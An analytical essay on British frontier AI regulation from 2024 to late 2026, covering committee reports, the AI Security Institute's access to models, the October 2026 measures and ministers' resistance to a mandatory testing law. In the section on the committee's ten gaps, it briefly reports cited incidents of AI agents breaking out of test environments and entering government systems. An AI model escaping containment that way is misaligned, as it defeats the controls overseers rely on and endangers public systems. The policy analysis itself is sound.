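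In its February 2024 report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Greenhalgh's answer was that voluntary agreements let officials begin at once. But such agreements are least useful with the companies that have the most to hide, and the need to begin quickly did not justify relying on them once the institute had staff and tests.

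### Whether the government had become too focused on safety

The same committee welcomed the summit and accepted the need for quick security evaluations, but concluded that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high‑stakes AI safety". It wanted ministers to return to the ambitions of the white paper and the 2021 National AI Strategy, and to add ethicists and social scientists to AISI's advisers.

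The peers had heard this complaint from several witnesses. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks, while its work on skills, adoption and help for disrupted industries was slipping. Moez Draief of the company Mozilla.ai said that people learn many of the skills needed for AI safety by working on commercial models, so a country without an AI industry may eventually struggle to staff a safety institute. Hogarth's recruitment problems suggest that Draief was right about a shortage of skilled people, although those problems began well before any pivot could have caused the shortage.

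Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, replied that the work was still balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. The figures partly support her. The government had announced £900 million for computing in March 2023 and a further £500 million in November, compared with an initial £100 million for the Taskforce. AISI's plans covered bias, privacy and effects on democracy as well as weapons. The committee had a stronger case about attention, because the Prime Minister, the summit and the new institute had all focused mainly on frontier risks for most of the autumn.

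The peers asked for compulsory tests and less emphasis on safety in the same report. They thought the risks were real, but judged a catastrophe, which they defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage, unlikely within three years. They could not rule one out, however, and were troubled that nobody had agreed on warning signs. They considered fears of human extinction exaggerated. A legal duty to submit a few powerful models for testing would have fitted this view, since it would have bound only a few companies and left ministers more time for everything else.

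In the *Government Response* (2024), UK ministers presented a single policy that combined pro-innovation regulation, to help the country benefit from AI, with a strong focus on safety, to deal with the risks.

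## Attempts since 2024 to bring frontier AI under law

On 6 February 2024, the UK government published its response to the white paper consultation. It kept the five principles and its reliance on existing regulators, and postponed a decision on whether to place a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. But in section 5.2, on "highly capable general-purpose AI", it argued that the few companies developing such models would probably need binding rules eventually.

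The new term meant much the same as frontier AI. The government put powerful models with a narrow purpose, such as those built only for biology, in a separate category because existing regulators were more likely to be able to deal with them.

### The case for binding rules, and the conditions

The government first accepted that its framework could miss significant risks from general-purpose models, though it still thought that regulating AI by its use was right for the large majority of systems. Existing law mostly applies to the organisations that use AI, which may be badly placed to find a flaw in the underlying model. Many regulators also struggled to enforce their rules against developers.

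In a fictional example, an accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies Ltd buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The model learned from biased employment data, and a rejected candidate, Ms Smith, brings a discrimination claim. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, in limited circumstances the supplier, and rarely the company that trained the model. The white paper's own recruitment example did not involve a foundation model, and it made existing laws look much more adequate.

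Voluntary measures would come first. Seven frontier AI companies had published their safety policies at the government's request before the Bletchley summit, in addition to the promises of access for AISI. Ministers acknowledged that voluntary measures had drawbacks, since companies were competing intensely, their commercial incentives might not match the public good, and agreements would be much harder to run if many more firms learned to build such models.

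A small number of developers might later face binding duties. The government suggested identifying them with a threshold based on both the compute used to train a model and tests of its abilities in risky areas. This was better than the white paper's idea of monitoring compute alone, and officials could change the threshold as AI advanced. The duties might cover disclosure about training data, risk management and corporate governance. The government also saw a growing consensus that it should explore testing models before release, even those that developers publish openly.

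But the government would consider legislating only under certain conditions:

1. Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
2. It had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. It was not confident enough that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
5. It was confident that a law would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

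The third condition is fairly easy to meet, because one important company refusing to cooperate is enough. The fifth is the hardest, because ministers must be confident about the effects of an untried law. The government named no measurements that would show whether any of the five had been met, so ministers could always decide that it was too early to legislate. The government was due to publish an update on the new duties by the end of 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*.

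### £10 million for the regulators

The government presented the response mainly as good news for regulators, under the headline *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. It admitted that some regulators were less prepared for AI than others, and gave regulators a total of £10 million to develop skills and tools. It had written to 14 bodies, including the medicines regulator and the Bank of England, asking for their AI plans by 30 April. An equal split among those 14 would have given each about £700,000.

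The Taskforce's initial £100 million was ten times the regulators' £10 million, and the £400 million committed to AISI was forty times as much. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because regulators also had their ordinary budgets, while AISI had to pay for computing power and for researchers whom companies wanted to hire. But the regulators had a much wider job, covering AI in hospitals, banks, schools and workplaces.

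In its final report on AI governance in May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" and asked the government to agree further funding with the regulators. The committee had also heard suggestions that some developers had not given AISI access to their models before release. It wanted the next government to name any developer that refused, and to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments proved inadequate. A general election campaign was already under way, and the Conservatives lost in July, before their promised update on the new duties was due.

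### Labour's promise

Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Conservatives had described something similar in section 5.2, but with conditions. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised only to seek appropriate legislation and announced no AI bill. In November, Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, said that the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

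By January 2025, the government was promising only to consult. The Guardian reported in February that ministers were holding the bill back partly to align with President Trump's administration, and in June that they had delayed it by at least another year in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. A narrow bill for a few developers would have been much easier to pass than one that also had to settle the dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

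Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This went against the advice of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which a year earlier had wanted more ethicists and social scientists advising the institute. The change gave the institute no legal powers.

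### A new minister and a second taskforce

By autumn 2026, DSIT no longer led on AI. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, worked from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, and had a seat at the cabinet table. DSIT's old subjects now appeared in the names of two other departments: the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

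AISI's department is less certain. AISI issued that October's AI measures jointly with the Cabinet Office, so the Cabinet Office may well have taken it over. But the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, also issued them, so joint publication does not prove that AISI belonged to the Cabinet Office.

The government also had a new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which had a different job from the research team of 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described the new taskforce as leading the government's wider work on AI's benefits and risks. It reported directly to the Prime Minister, and its chair was Lord Vallance, who as Sir Patrick Vallance had written the 2023 review that the white paper cited.

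Much of the 2023 framework had survived the change of government. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said that Britain relied on sector-based oversight of AI (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). Ministers were less sure that this was enough. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee covering business and science, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was examining how "our existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond and keeping the full range of interventions under consideration.

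### The measures of 12 October 2026

Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October and announced several measures the same day. The largest practical measure was to extend the defensive work of two pilot programmes, which had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. The government would also plan how to respond when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. It would support ways of verifying companies' claims about how they develop and test their models.

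Narayan also told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Officials had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Almost three years after the Bletchley summit, ministers still had to negotiate the institute's access, which now seemed to depend on Washington as well as on the companies.

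Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, told the audience, "We will legislate wherever necessary," but he stressed that law alone would not be enough. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. The history supports his case for expertise inside government, and AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. But the inspectors of 1833 also had a legal right to enter mills, and AISI had no comparable right of entry.

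Narayan's message to companies that could not control a system's risks was "do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This was a request, as he had no power to order them to comply.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The October measure closest to a new law concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill would mainly protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. Narayan said the government was considering how the bill's regime could also deal with AI, including the risk that people lose control of a system, and how organisations could report near misses.

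A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and more detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, saying it would give the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

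Both accounts can be right, because a clause can give ministers wide powers that they intend to use narrowly. If Smith's reading is correct, the amendment would be the first legal basis for something like compulsory testing of frontier models in the UK, even though it came in a bill about cyber security. Ministers would still have to decide in later regulations which companies to cover and what to ask of them, and a future government could leave the powers unused. Enforcement would also be difficult against a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

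The bill's reporting duty would require regulated organisations to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious cyber incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. The rules would also cover incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service.

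If an AI agent broke into a British data centre, the company running the centre would have a day to report the break-in. The agent's developer might know far more about why it happened, but these rules apply to the operators of services, so the developer's duties would depend on the new amendment and the regulations made under it.

The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

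### Ten gaps

Byrne's committee published its report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) contains the most complete official list of what the UK's arrangements for frontier AI lacked. The MPs, from three parties, praised AISI's work, but found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They identified ten gaps, which fall roughly into four groups:

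- Standards: nobody had defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- Information: the government had no statutory power to get access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no right to evidence of safety before release, and no mandatory reporting of incidents.
- Control: there were too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
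- Afterwards: people harmed by AI had inadequate routes to redress, and whistleblowers had too little protection.

Several of these gaps were already visible in 2023, when the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the white paper. The gap on internal use is newer, because a company can now run a powerful agent on its own systems for months before selling it. The committee cited recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

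The MPs said voluntary cooperation had made AISI's "invaluable work" possible, but did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. The lack of guaranteed action matters most, because the company's view would prevail even if AISI had found a dangerous ability in time.

Members of the House of Lords had been considering the same problem, and in September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Such powers would help with a model that runs on a company's own computers but would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee's emphasis on checks before release makes more sense for those models.

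The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought more than one law would be needed. It suggested combining targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. This goes much further than Labour originally promised, and is probably more than Parliament could pass quickly. Compulsory access and incident reporting would be sensible first steps, because they would give ministers the facts they need to judge the rest.

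### Would a British law cost Britain its access?

Reynolds gave the government's main objection on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December. He rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the Prime Minister (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

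Reynolds argued that a British law would not work and could do harm. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), a Press Association report, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. The most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying a law would be "counterproductive" if Britain lost access to frontier models as a result.

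Both arguments have some merit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself noted that firms in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British test would not stop a criminal abroad from using a model released elsewhere. If developers stopped selling to Britain, its businesses and hospitals would lose a good deal, as would the government's cyber defences, which now use frontier AI. AISI might also lose early access to a company's models if it left the British market.

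But the first argument sets the standard too high. A testing law that didn't eliminate the risks could still be worth passing if it gave the government reliable warning of a dangerous ability, in time to prepare hospitals, banks and the police before a model came out.

The argument about access depends on what the law would require. Leading companies already let AISI test some of their models before release. Requiring them to continue would change little for them and would put the same burden on competitors that now refuse. Few would probably abandon the British market over that. A power to block a release, or to demand a model's weights, would give them a much better reason to leave. Reynolds's objection is therefore quite strong against the more ambitious items on the committee's list, but fairly weak against compulsory access for testers. It is also hard to reconcile with the October amendment,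 if that does allow ministers to inspect foreign AI companies.

The committee's findings suggest that the first four conditions of February 2024, which never bound the Labour government, had largely been met. The committee found serious gaps in the existing safeguards, proposed specific remedies, could not rely on every company to cooperate, and found that the state had no legal power to compel them. Reynolds was in effect disputing the fifth condition, that a law could reduce risk without unduly harming innovation. Ministers could test his prediction by asking the main developers, before drafting anything, which duties they would accept and which would make them withdraw.

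The government's alternative was to work with other countries. Narayan said AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety in the same year. An agreement with the US and China would largely address Reynolds's worry about acting alone. Britain would still need its own law, because a convention normally binds governments, and the UK would need powers over companies to meet its obligations.
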